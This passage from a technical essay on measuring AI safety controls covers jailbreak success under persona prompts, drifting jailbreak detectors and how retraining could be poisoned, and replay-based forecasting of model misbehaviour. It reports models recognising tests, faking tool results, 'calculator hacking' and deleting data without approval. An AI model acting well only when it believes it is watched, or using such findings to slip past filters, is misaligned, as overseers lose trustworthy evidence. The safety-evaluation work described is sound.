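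Real attackers' incentives also differ from those of the programmes' participants. The prototype's top reward was $15,000, and the later programmes paid at most $25,000 to $35,000. Someone who could sell a jailbreak for more, or who wanted to use it, would have reason to work longer and no reason to report it. The programmes also paid for breadth, but a criminal who already knew most of a process might need only one of the eight answers.

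Other differences made the testers' job easier than a real attacker's. In the demonstration, an automated grader told participants whether each answer was detailed enough. A real attacker would have to find out by following the dangerous instructions, which is slower and riskier. Anthropic also left the demonstration's filters unchanged for the whole week. On a live service, the operator could investigate users who repeatedly triggered the filters and fix weaknesses as they were found. This helps less if the operator is slow to notice, and an attacker can spread attempts over several accounts.

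Getting past the filter may also make the model less useful. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions under two attacks of the kind that had beaten the previous design. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and 49% with the other. An attacker using either would receive many wrong answers and might not be able to tell which ones were wrong. But the loss varied between the two attacks, and Cunningham and colleagues expect that attackers could develop new ones that preserve more of the model's ability.

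## Changes to the control, its users and its attackers

The chat operator's pass logs cover one filter in front of one model over six months. Since then, the system, its users and its attackers may all have changed. Zhao's formula for the failure probability weights the control's chance of missing each demand, $m(x)$, by that demand's share of all demands, $P(x)$. A new model or a rewritten system prompt can make the control respond differently to the same demand, which changes $m(x)$. New users or a newly popular jailbreak change the mix of demands, $P(x)$, even if the control treats each demand as before. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) makes the same distinction for driverless cars, where a software update changes the system and a move to another city changes the conditions.

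| Event | Response to the same demand | Mix of demands |
|---|---|---|
| The operator moves the filter's threshold | changes | stays the same at first |
| The operator puts a new model behind the filter | changes | stays the same at first |
| The service opens in another country | stays the same | changes |
| Users share a new jailbreak | stays the same | changes |
| The model gets a web browser | changes | changes |

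The browser changes both because the model can now do more, and because it reads web pages in which strangers may have planted instructions.

A new policy changes which requests count as demands on the control. If the operator forbids a kind of medical advice that it used to allow, some answers that were acceptable last month would now be misses. An operator who kept the full responses can grade them again under the new policy.

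An older log is more likely to be out of date because more may have changed since the tests, but age is only a proxy for change. If the operator replaced the model this morning, last night's log may no longer apply. A two-year-old log may still be valid for an internal tool that nobody has altered and whose users still send the same requests. A rule that discards logs after 90 days would keep the first log and discard the second.

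The mix of demands can also change without new users or new attacks. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in at least six incidents between 1985 and 1987. One of its software faults appeared only when the operator typed an unusual sequence of keys within eight seconds. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) recounts that operators needed practice before they could type that fast. The early record of safe treatments came partly from operators who were still too slow to trigger the fault.

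### The same attack under a different system prompt

A system prompt can weaken a control even if it wasn't written with safety in mind. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters for seven openly available models. They use "operational state" to mean the condition that earlier instructions and conversation put a model in. They compared a default state with five others, each created by a system prompt that gave the model a persona based on one of the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

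For each model, Park and colleagues used three published attack methods to prepare jailbreaks for 50 harmful requests in the default state. They then sent exactly the same text to the model in all six states, at temperature zero. The plain requests, without a jailbreak, failed in every state. With one of the attack methods, the share of the 50 requests that succeeded was:

| Model | Default state | Lowest with a persona | Highest with a persona |
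|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2% | 10% | 58% |
| Llama 2 13B | 14% | 6% | 38% |
| Llama 3 8B | 88% | 72% | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 38% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92% | 90% | 96% |
| Mistral 7B | 98% | 92% | 100% |
| Vicuna 7B | 96% | 94% | 98% |

This attack nearly always defeated the last three models, whatever their state. Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 look equally weak in the default state, but Llama 3.1's vulnerability varies far more between personas. Personas can also make an attack less successful. Another method's success rate against Llama 3.1 8B fell from 54% in the default state to 2% with one persona.

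No persona was safe or unsafe in general. The conscientious persona raised the success rate against Llama 2 7B by 56 percentage points with one attack method, by 4 with a second and not at all with the third. The wording also mattered. On Llama 2 13B, the agreeable persona lowered the success rate from 14% to 6%, but when Park and colleagues tested ten rewordings of the persona, the average success rate was 18.4%. An operator who had tested only the original wording would have concluded that the persona made the model safer.

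In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one persona gave a higher success rate than the default. If the six states differed only by chance, the default would have the highest rate about one time in six, so some persona would still beat it in 17 or 18 of the 21 combinations. But the researchers had prepared the attacks against the default state, which should have favoured high rates there. Individual swings are also too large to be chance, such as the rise from 2% to 58%, or from one request in 50 to 29.

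Personality prompts are an artificial test, so Park and colleagues also tried 15 role prompts from a public collection, such as "English Translator" and "Math Teacher". The success rate in the default state was 14%. A philosophy tutor prompt raised it by 50 percentage points, and a performance engineer prompt lowered it by 10.

A log supports claims only about the state in which it was recorded. An assessor who saw Llama 2 7B pass 49 of 50 attacks in the default state would calculate a 95% upper bound of about 9% on its failure probability for such attacks. When one ordinary paragraph of instructions gave the model the conscientious persona, it failed on 58% of the same attacks. The bound was correct for the default state, but it would not have applied to a customer who added that paragraph.

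The models in this study are small, several are years old, and none had a separate filter. If the chat operator's filter reads only the user's messages, the system prompt might not affect it, but it would still affect the model behind the filter. The operator can find out by repeating the tests with a random sample of the system prompts that customers use, weighted by traffic. This would cover ordinary customers, but not a customer who wants to misuse the model and can try many system prompts to find the one that works best.

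Testing every prompt takes time, and the model's internal activity may help testers choose which prompts to test first. Park and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict whether a jailbreak would succeed from the model's activity just before it answered. The classifier's average scores for the six original states had a correlation of 0.94 with the success rates, but it had learned from those same states. The correlation was 0.61 on the role prompts, which is too weak for the classifier to replace the tests.

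### A fixed detector against newer jailbreaks

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow et al., 2025) studies the opposite case, in which the control stays fixed and the attacks change. Its dataset contains about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated between February and December 2023. Around 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from archived copies of a website where people posted and voted on them. For each day, the researchers drew ten at random, favouring those that had many votes or were gaining them quickly. The dates and votes are real, but the mix of attacks partly simulates what users would have chosen.

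The researchers trained a detector on the first month of data and left it unchanged. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Rerunning the original tests would not have revealed this decline, because the detector would still have given the same verdict on every message from the first month.

They then updated the detector every week without further human labelling. The current detector labelled that week's messages as jailbreaks or harmless, and the researchers added those labels to the training data without correcting them and trained a new detector on all the data so far. With the threshold set so that the detectors wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless requests, the fixed detector missed 4.2% of jailbreaks over the whole period and the updated one missed 0.3%. A detector trained each week on correct human labels also missed 0.3%.

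This worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly. Each week's detector could still recognise nearly all of the next week's jailbreaks, and training on them prepared it for the slightly different ones that followed. When the researchers started with one week of labelled data instead of a month and retrained only every two months, the updated detector caught no more jailbreaks than one they never updated. When they saved computing time by retraining only on the half of the messages that the detector was least sure about, it caught 97.8% of jailbreaks, slightly fewer than the fixed detector's 98.0%.

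The operator also can't tell from the detector's own labels whether self-labelling is working. If the detector misses a jailbreak, it labels the message harmless, so a log built from its own labels would show no misses in any week. This would be true of both the updated detector and the fixed one, even in the fixed detector's ninth month. Piet and colleagues could measure the decline only because they had labels from another source.

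A separate monitor is designed to detect attacks unlike anything in the training data by examining how a message affects a model. It first checks whether the model's answer was harmful. If so, a language model separates the suspected jailbreak wrapper from the request inside it. The monitor then puts ten other harmful requests, each about a different kind of harm, into the same wrapper and sends them to a small test model. If the answers contain at least five kinds of harm, the monitor classifies the wrapper as a jailbreak.

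On the 2023 data, the monitor did worse than the updated detector, catching 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had drawn a harmful answer and wrongly flagging 1% of harmless requests. But it did much better than the detector on two automated attacks that were absent from the data. Among the attempts that drew a harmful answer, the monitor caught 51% for one attack and 79% for the other, while the updated detector caught 10% and 14%.

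The monitor detects an attack after the model has answered, so it can't prevent the first harm, but it can alert the operator to a new type of attack. Piet and colleagues suggest using the monitor to bring possible threats to human analysts. If the chat service handled ten million messages in six months, a 1% false-alarm rate would give the staff up to 100,000 harmless messages to check.

The study assumes that attackers don't know about the detector or don't try to get around it. The rise in the miss rate from 0.2% to 5.5% therefore comes from ordinary changes in what people were sharing, and attackers who aimed at the detector could have raised it further or faster. They might also have exploited the weekly retraining by sending messages that the detector would wrongly label harmless and then be retrained on. The data cover only manually written, single-message jailbreaks that work for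 many different requests. Attacks spread over several messages may change at a different speed, and data from 2023 don't show how quickly attacks change now.

### Recalculating the bound for a new mix

If the control has stayed the same and only the mix has changed, an operator can reuse old results by sorting demands into types. Let $q_j$ be the share of current demands that belong to type $j$, and $p_j$ the control's failure probability on that type. The current failure probability is

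$$p=\sum_j q_j\,p_j.$$

Suppose 2,900 of the operator's 3,000 clean tests were direct requests and 100 used role play. By the 3/n rule, the upper bounds are about 0.1% for direct requests and 3% for role play. If role play now makes up 30% of attacks, the bound on the current failure probability is

$$0.7\times0.1\%+0.3\times3\%\approx1\%.$$

This is ten times the bound the operator calculated from all 3,000 tests, even though the log contains both types and no misses.

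The increase is much larger if the log contains no tests of a type. Suppose 20% of current attacks are of a new type. The log is then compatible with the filter missing all of them, so their $p_j$ could be 100%. If the 0.1% bound still holds for the other 80%, the upper bound on the current failure probability is

$$0.8\times0.1\%+0.2\times100\%\approx20\%.$$

The updated detector in *JailbreaksOverTime* missed 86% of the successful attempts with one of the two unfamiliar attacks and 90% with the other. If one in five attacks had been of either type, the misses on those alone would have produced an overall miss rate of 17% or 18%, so a bound of 20% does not seem too cautious.

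More tests of the old types barely help. If the operator ran 30,000 of them without a miss, the bound would fall from 20.08% to 20.01%. Sixty clean tests of the new type would lower it to about 1.1%. (The two bounds in that sum can each be wrong 5% of the time. Allowing for this, the combined 95% bound is about 1.3%.)

The formula uses the current shares $q_j$, which the operator can't calculate from a log of blocks because the log omits attacks that the filter missed. The operator has to estimate the shares from a sample that includes messages the filter allowed, or from outside reports of what attackers are using.

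The types also have to be narrow enough. If "role play" covers simple stories in the old tests but elaborate games with many characters in current use, $p_j$ has changed even though the filter hasn't, and the old figure no longer applies. If the operator has changed the filter or the model, every $p_j$ is in doubt, and the formula can't correct for that.

A determined attacker can choose to send only the type of input that the filter handles worst, so the filter's failure probability against this attacker is the largest $p_j$, not the weighted average.

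### "Proven in use"

Safety engineers often want to reuse a component that has a good record in another plant. IEC 61508, a standard for safety equipment containing electronics and software, allows this if the component is "proven in use". The equipment maker Omron's *Can An E/E/PE Safety-Related System Contain Hardware And/Or Software* reproduces guidance on the conditions. The earlier use must be the same as the planned use or sufficiently close to it. If the two differ at all, analysis and tests must show that hidden design faults are unlikely enough for the planned use. The failure rates need a sufficient statistical basis, and the assessor must consider how complex and novel the component is and what a failure would cause.

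The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023) adds minimum practical requirements, including records of hours in use, a history of firmware revisions and a system for separating safe failures from dangerous ones. Schäbe and Braband derive similar requirements from the mathematics of rare failures. They require all failures to be observable and recorded, and they usually count a component with a bug fix as a different component.

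The chat operator's logs would not qualify. The live log omits attacks the control missed, and the scripted attacks aren't close to current use if they leave out a type that makes up a fifth of current attacks.

Even an accurate record from similar conditions can mislead. The European rocket Ariane 5 reused a navigation subsystem from Ariane 4, and the engineers cut back on testing because it had worked so well. The subsystem had not changed in any way that mattered, but the new rocket flew a different path with greater horizontal acceleration. On its first flight, in 1996, this produced a value larger than any on Ariane 4 flights and too large for the old software to convert. The main and backup computers both crashed, and the rocket was lost.

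Ladkin (2013), in *Assessing Critical SW as "Proven in Use"*, gives an invented example of a smaller difference. A temperature sensor has run for half a million hours without a dangerous failure, usually at about 100°C. When it occasionally reaches 500°C, the plant shuts down and the sensor's software restarts. A new customer runs the sensor at the higher temperature for a few hours every day, which is still within its specification. The sensor also has new supporting chips, which report errors more often in the heat. Without a restart, the errors accumulate and the software fails about once a fortnight, whereas the customer needed it to fail no more than about once in ten years.

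An assessor in this example had judged the old and new uses "sufficiently similar". Ladkin argues that this wording is too lax, and that a statistical claim requires the same distribution of software inputs in both uses and perfect detection of failures. Ladkin's *Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions for SW* (2013) reports that a German standards committee drafted conditions along these lines. The International Electrotechnical Commission's later specification for reused software, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2016), restricts proven-in-use claims to the lower two of IEC 61508's four safety levels. It also warns that hidden internal states can make software behave differently even when all the recorded conditions match.

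A public chat service cannot realistically meet a requirement for identical inputs. A requirement for unchanged software is also difficult. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) interprets the standards as requiring exactly the same program and a long record, for example a year or more, and notes that this can stop developers from improving a machine-learning component by retraining it.

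Piet and colleagues' results show how severe that conflict can be. Their fixed detector could have built up a nine-month record, but its performance declined. Weekly retraining kept performance high but left each version only a week to build a record. The data contain about 90 jailbreaks a week, so even a week with no misses would support an upper bound of only about 3% on the miss rate, ten times the retrained detector's actual miss rate. To claim more, an operator would have to show that some of the evidence about one version carries over to the next.

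### Assuming that the new context is no worse

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues propose a way to reuse part of an old record. They extend conservative Bayesian inference, which calculates the lowest confidence consistent with a few stated beliefs. The assessor adds a belief, held with probability $\varphi$, that the failure probability is no higher in the new context than in the old one, and then combines the evidence of failure-free operation from both contexts.

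Their example is a driverless car that has driven in a city in winter and will now drive there in summer. For each season, the assessor is 80% confident that the car fails in at most one scenario in 10,000, and wants to claim that it fails in at most one in 1,000, the same figures as the chat operator's. Adverse conditions make up 14% of winter scenarios and 9% of summer ones, so the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the reported confidence is 84.4% with no winter record and 89.9% with 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues estimate that 1,000 winter scenarios count for as much as about 120 summer ones.

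The two percentages appear to be too high. With no winter record, the formula for a single context applies, and it gives 82.7%. With 1,000 winter scenarios, the following prior satisfies every stated belief but gives only 84.7%:

| Prior probability | Failure probability in winter | Failure probability in summer |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 10% | 1 | 0.0001 |
| 10% | just above 0.001 | the same as in winter |
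| 10% | 0 | just above 0.001 |

The method is supposed to report the lowest confidence that any such prior gives, so the answer can't be 89.9%. The estimated exchange rate is more reliable. Raising confidence from 82.7% to 84.7% would take about 160 more summer scenarios, so the winter record is equivalent to at most that many.

The old record is such weak evidence because of the case in the last row of the table, a car that never fails in winter but fails too often in summer. No amount of winter driving provides evidence against this case, and a very long clean record even makes it more probable, as with tests that all share one outcome. With 30,000 winter scenarios and the same 200 summer ones, this prior gives a confidence of only 29%. Zhao and colleagues found the same effect in an earlier version of the method and called it "too good to be true".

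That earlier version also covers updates to the system, which Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave for future work. It requires no separate belief about how reliable the new version is, only that it is no worse than the old one with probability $\varphi$. Using the chat operator's beliefs about the old filter and its 3,000 clean tests, the method gives these results for an updated filter before any new tests:

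| Confidence that the new filter is no worse ($\varphi$) | Guaranteed confidence that it misses at most one in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 99% | 97% |
| 90% | 83% |
| 50% | 30% |
| 20% or less | 0% |

At 100% confidence, the old passes count as if the operator had run them on the new filter. As doubt increases, they count for less, and the value of the log soon depends mainly on $\varphi$. In Zhao and colleagues' driverless-car example, the old version needed 69 million miles without a fatality to support a safety claim. If the assessor is 99% confident that a new version is no worse, the new version needs another 19 million miles to support the same claim. At 80% confidence, it needs another 170 million, more than the old version needed.

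An assessor can sometimes justify a high $\varphi$ for a change to the control. If the operator makes the filter's threshold stricter and changes nothing else, the filter still blocks every message it blocked before. It therefore can't miss more than it did on any mix of demands, although it may stop more harmless messages. The same is true of adding a second filter after the first, as long as the surrounding software still acts on both filters' decisions. Retraining doesn't guarantee this, because a retrained filter may miss messages it used to block, as some of the self-labelled detectors apparently did.

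The claim that failures have not become more likely is harder to justify when the demands on a control change. If a self-driving car fails in 0.1% of adverse winter scenarios and 1% of adverse summer ones, perhaps because of low sun, adverse conditions can cause more failures in summer despite being rarer. Unlike the weather, attackers learn what makes a control fail and share what they find, so a comparison of last year's attacks with this month's may not predict next month's.

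The assumption is more credible if the change takes options away from attackers. An operator might restrict the service to customers whose identity it has checked, and suspend those who repeatedly trigger the filter. This would remove most of the people who came to the old service to attack it, though an attacker could still be approved as a customer or take over an approved customer's account. The assumption has little support if the same service stays open to the same public for another year with the same filter. Piet and colleagues' fixed detector became worse under those conditions even though nobody was trying to defeat it. An operator who thinks there is an 80% chance that next year's attacks will be harder to stop than last year's has a $\varphi$ of 20%, and the 3,000 old passes give that operator no guarantee about next year.

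## Replaying logged conversations through the current system

When an update makes old passes unreliable, the logged inputs can still be useful. In a replay, the operator keeps what users sent, discards the old responses, has the candidate system generate new ones, and grades those.

The chat operator could replay the 10,000 blocked messages through a retrained filter. If the new filter allowed some of the harmful ones, the operator would know that the update had introduced new misses. To estimate a failure rate, the operator has to replay a random sample of everything users sent, because the blocked messages don't include the harmful ones the old filter missed.

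### How Deployment Simulation works

OpenAI published a method of this kind, called Deployment Simulation, in June 2026. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. *Sample the inputs.* Pick user messages at random from recent live conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
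2. *Generate new responses.* Have the candidate model answer each message, in conditions as close as possible to those of the live service.
3. *Look for new problems.* Run an automated audit of the responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. *Make the forecast.* Add any new kinds to the list, fix the grader's instructions, and measure how often each kind occurs. That rate is the forecast for live use.
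5. *Check the forecast.* After release, run the same graders on live conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four deployments (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, ranging from hateful content to lying about tool use. They registered forecasts before the release, then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts in April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

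The rates are per 100,000 responses of all kinds, while the failure probability is per demand. If 36 responses in 100,000 contain harassment, the model may have failed on 36 of 100 requests for it or on 36 of 10,000. So the rate shows how much harmful output to expect without measuring how well the control handles harmful requests.

### Replay compared with a hard test suite

OpenAI normally tests for disallowed content with a suite called Challenging Prompts. According to its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the suite is built around conversations that existing models weren't yet handling well. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe answers to 21% of the suite's harassment prompts, but only 0.063% of its live responses contained harassment.

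Williams and colleagues tested whether a hard suite can still show if a new model is better or worse than the last one. They looked at three releases and the nine kinds of disallowed content that both replay and Challenging Prompts covered. The live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Replay predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, and Challenging Prompts in 7.

Three of the five cases where the two methods differ concern extremism. None of the four models gave an unsafe answer to any of the suite's extremism prompts, so Challenging Prompts predicted no change each time, but the live rate went from 0.1 per 100,000 to 2.0, then 0.8, then 4.6. Rates this low depend on very few responses, since 2 per 100,000 is about four in a sample of 200,000. Excluding extremism, replay scores 9 of 10 and Challenging Prompts 7 of 10. For the 14 changes smaller than 1.5-fold,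 neither method did much better than guessing.

Replay also gives a rate directly, whereas results from a hard suite must be converted into one. For each category, Williams and colleagues fitted a line relating the suite's results to live rates for three earlier models, then used it to forecast GPT-5.4's rate. Replay was more accurate in six of the nine categories. For help with non-violent crime, GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe answers on the suite, and the fitted line gave a forecast of 0.7 per 100,000. The forecast from replay was 12.0, and the live rate was 11.4. Replay's overall advantage was statistically significant (p = 0.047), but the team had corrected errors in the analysis after seeing the outcomes, so they don't treat this as confirmation.

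### Replay compared with the previous model's rates

A simpler forecast, which requires no new responses, is that the new model will misbehave as often as the previous one did. Williams and colleagues had predicted that replay would beat this forecast for GPT-5.4, but the test did not support their prediction (p = 0.66). Replay scored better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average across all 20.

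These six categories show some of replay's successes and failures, in responses per 100,000:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast by replay | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
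| Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The previous rates were hard to improve on as forecasts because many rates changed little. The live rate changed by less than a factor of 1.5 in nine categories, and the previous rate was the better forecast in six of them. In the 11 categories where the rate changed more, replay was the better forecast in eight.

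But a developer can't use that split to choose between the forecasts, because nobody knows before release which rates will move. The developer can see where replay predicts a large change. In eight categories, the replay forecast differed from the previous rate by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay was closer to the actual rate in four of them, and the previous rate was closer in the other four.

This is evidence in favour of historical rates. The last version's failure rate, measured on a fair sample of live traffic, is a reasonable forecast for the next version, at least when the two versions are similar and serve the same public. OpenAI got its previous rates by grading a large random sample of responses, which included harmful ones that had reached users. The chat operator's log of blocks does not provide a failure rate.

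Replay can also predict changes, unlike a forecast that assumes there will be none. It does this best when the developer replays both the old and the new model on the same inputs. Replay estimated the rate of hate at 14.3 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 and 25.1 for GPT-5.4. Both estimates were too low, but the live rate did rise, from about 18 to 39. The results on direction come from pairs of replays like this, in which a constant bias cancels out.

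### Where the largest error came from

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast over the three releases was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the live rate is 10 per 100,000, a forecast with that error is 15 or 6.7. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model does arithmetic with its browser tool while behaving as though it had searched the web. Replay forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the live rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Replay predicted a sharp fall from GPT-5.2's rate, but the rate more than tripled.

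Such an error has two possible sources. The old conversations may differ from those that users have with the new model, or the test environment may differ from the live service. To separate them, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own live conversations. Let $r(A \to B)$ be the rate when model $A$ answers conversations logged with model $B$, and let $r(A)$ be model $A$'s live rate. Then

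$$\frac{r(5.4)}{r(5.4\to5.2)}=\frac{r(5.4)}{r(5.4\to5.4)}\times\frac{r(5.4\to5.4)}{r(5.4\to5.2)}.$$

Only the environment differs in the first fraction on the right, and only the inputs differ in the second. The two errors can be in opposite directions and partly cancel.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, no forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been wrong by a factor of more than about 2.5. The environment must therefore account for a factor of at least eight in the calculator hacking error. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated responses with different software from the live service. They have since corrected this.

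An operator can check for this kind of error before releasing anything by replaying the current model on its own conversations and comparing the results with its live rates. OpenAI did this for GPT-5.4 while preparing the next model. The rates sometimes differed significantly, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes the method as "still experimental". A good match for the current model is reassuring, but it may not carry over to a new model, which may use tools that the current one rarely uses.

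Tools are the hardest part of the environment to reproduce. A coding agent may run commands, edit files and contact other services hundreds of times in one task, and the results depend on the state of those systems at the time. Giving an unreleased model access to the real systems could cause the harm that the developer wants to forecast. Williams and colleagues instead had a second language model write the tools' outputs. They showed a judge, also a language model, one real and one simulated run, and asked which was real. At first the judge chose the simulated run as the real one only 11.6% of the time. The team then gave the simulator the original run, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool outputs and read-only access to network services. The figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

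### Which conversations to replay

Rates also changed while a single model was in use. For the typical category, they varied more within one deployment than from one model to the next, although the largest changes came with new models. Users may not be the only reason, because OpenAI also updated system prompts and other settings during the deployments. Whatever the cause, a "previous rate" depends on which weeks it was measured in.

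This variation is a reason to replay recent traffic. The GPT-5.4 forecasts used conversations from 11 December to 31 January, and the live measurements began on 12 March. Williams and colleagues had chosen a long period because it covers more kinds of use and evens out seasonal changes. They now think the latest conversations might have worked better, but they infer this from how much the rates varied, which is weaker evidence than directly comparing forecasts from old and recent traffic. An operator who knows how the mix of requests has shifted can also reweight the replay results by type, as they can with old passes.

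Outside assessors usually can't see private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested a public substitute, WildChat. It contains a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024 with users who received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to have their chats published. Sheahan and Carroll took about 100,000 of these conversations and had recent OpenAI models write new final responses.

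The conversations were two to three years old but still informative. Williams and colleagues report that estimates from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44 across GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent ChatGPT traffic. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would have the lower live rate, they were right 63.9% of the time. Old inputs can also expose new faults. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the WildChat replay produced it at a rate similar to the live one.

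Forecasts based on WildChat were much less accurate for six categories tied to tool use, such as false claims about tools or completed work. Sheahan and Carroll describe the errors there as about 37 times larger than in the other categories. That number is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 times over eight kinds of misalignment, because those eight include all six tool-related ones. The finding that tool use makes the forecasts worse is more dependable than the number. A plausible explanation is that about two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and such short chats rarely involve long tasks with tools.

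Outside assessors are at a further disadvantage because developers don't usually show them a model's full reasoning. Williams and colleagues repeated the WildChat test with that reasoning hidden from the grader. The average error for misalignment rose from 2.5 times to 3.1 times, but the difference could be due to chance.

### Tests that a model can recognise

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, and invented tests are often recognisable. Williams and colleagues measured how recognisable various inputs are by giving GPT-5.2, in fresh sessions, complete records of its own runs and asking whether each came from live use or an evaluation. They also checked how often the model's reasoning during the original run had mentioned an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intended.

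| Source of the run | Classed as a test when asked | Reasoning mentioned an alignment test |
|---|---|---|
| Live traffic | 5.38% | 0.018% |
| Replay | 5.12% | 0.007% |
| Tests for scheming (deception or sabotage) | 99.99% | 26.80% |
| Tests for cheating on a task's scoring | 100% | 1.20% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% |

Two other test suites, both private, scored 98.9% and 99.5% in the first column. The detector mostly relied on obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Most of the live conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with school work. The comparison doesn't include Challenging Prompts, which come from real conversations and so may be harder to recognise as tests.

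A simple calculation shows why a pass on a recognisable test may not carry over to live use. Suppose a model misses a share $a$ of harmful requests when it takes them for tests, and a share $b$ when it takes them for real. If it takes a share $t$ of all harmful requests for tests, its failure probability is

$$t\,a+(1-t)\,b.$$

In a recognisable suite, $t$ is close to 1 and the log measures $a$. In live use, $t$ is probably small, so the failure probability depends mainly on $b$. If the model behind the chat operator's filter recognised 99% of the 3,000 scripted attacks, only 30 of the passes would be evidence about $b$. By the 3/n rule, the upper bound on $b$ would be about 10%, a hundred times the operator's original figure.

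If the model behaves the same either way, $a$ equals $b$ and recognition does no harm. This is probably true of a simple filter that only classifies text, but it may not be true of models that reason about their situation. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that its model o3 sometimes remarked that a task looked like a test of alignment, and that this influenced how often it misbehaved. If a model behaves well because it expects someone to check, it will behave well in live use only when it has that expectation. Recognition can also make a model look worse than it is, since a model may act carelessly if it believes that nothing in the environment is real.

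Replay reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal tasks from its coding agent, Codex, with both GPT-6 Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without approval, in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. When a judge was asked to pick the real run from a pair, it chose Astra's simulated run 42.6% of the time.

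Some of Astra's improvement could therefore come from recognising the simulation. When OpenAI left out tasks in which either model's reasoning showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. That makes recognition a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, because OpenAI also found that Astra's written reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did about theirs. The 0.76% is also an imperfect baseline because several models produced the original traffic, and OpenAI considers the judge's 42.6% more informative.

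Apollo Research, an outside organisation, tested Astra for deception and sabotage in invented scenarios. It found open signs of test awareness in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo did not regard the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about the model's alignment, because of this awareness and because it had only three days for testing.

### What replay leaves out

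Replay can't measure very rare failures. OpenAI puts the limit in its experiments at about one in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a replay of one million has about a 10% chance of including it. The search for unknown problems has a similar limit. An audit of about 700,000 live GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind of misalignment, which Williams and colleagues take as evidence that no such kind occurred in more than about 3 responses per 100,000. This assumes that the audit never overlooks a kind that appears at least ten times. Their main evidence that such audits work is that one would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, but calculator hacking is a single, fairly common fault that they already knew about.

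A forecast may also match the measured live rate even though both are wrong. Williams and colleagues used the same graders before and after release, so a grader that misses half of all harassment would halve both figures.

The logged users were responding to the old model. If that model refused a request and the user reworded it, the log contains the reworded version, even though the new model might have answered the original. The method also stops after one new response, so it can't show what the user would have asked next. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts. But those experiments involved fairly similar models, and if a new model has very different abilities, users may make requests that appear in no old log.

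OpenAI's published forecasts for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 cover the models without the company's other safeguards, so OpenAI expected live rates to be lower. To make a claim about a whole service, an operator has to replay the conversations through all of it, including the filters.

Replay does not measure how well a control resists determined attackers, because logged attacks are fixed and do not change in response to the control. These attackers may also be missing from the sample. The ChatGPT study left out temporary chats, conversations with file attachments, traffic from software developers' own applications, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. An attacker who wanted to avoid attention could easily be excluded for one of these reasons.

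## Tests and audits that reveal current gaps

Replay tests a new system before its release. After release, the operator needs monitoring that can record misses, which a count of blocks can't do.

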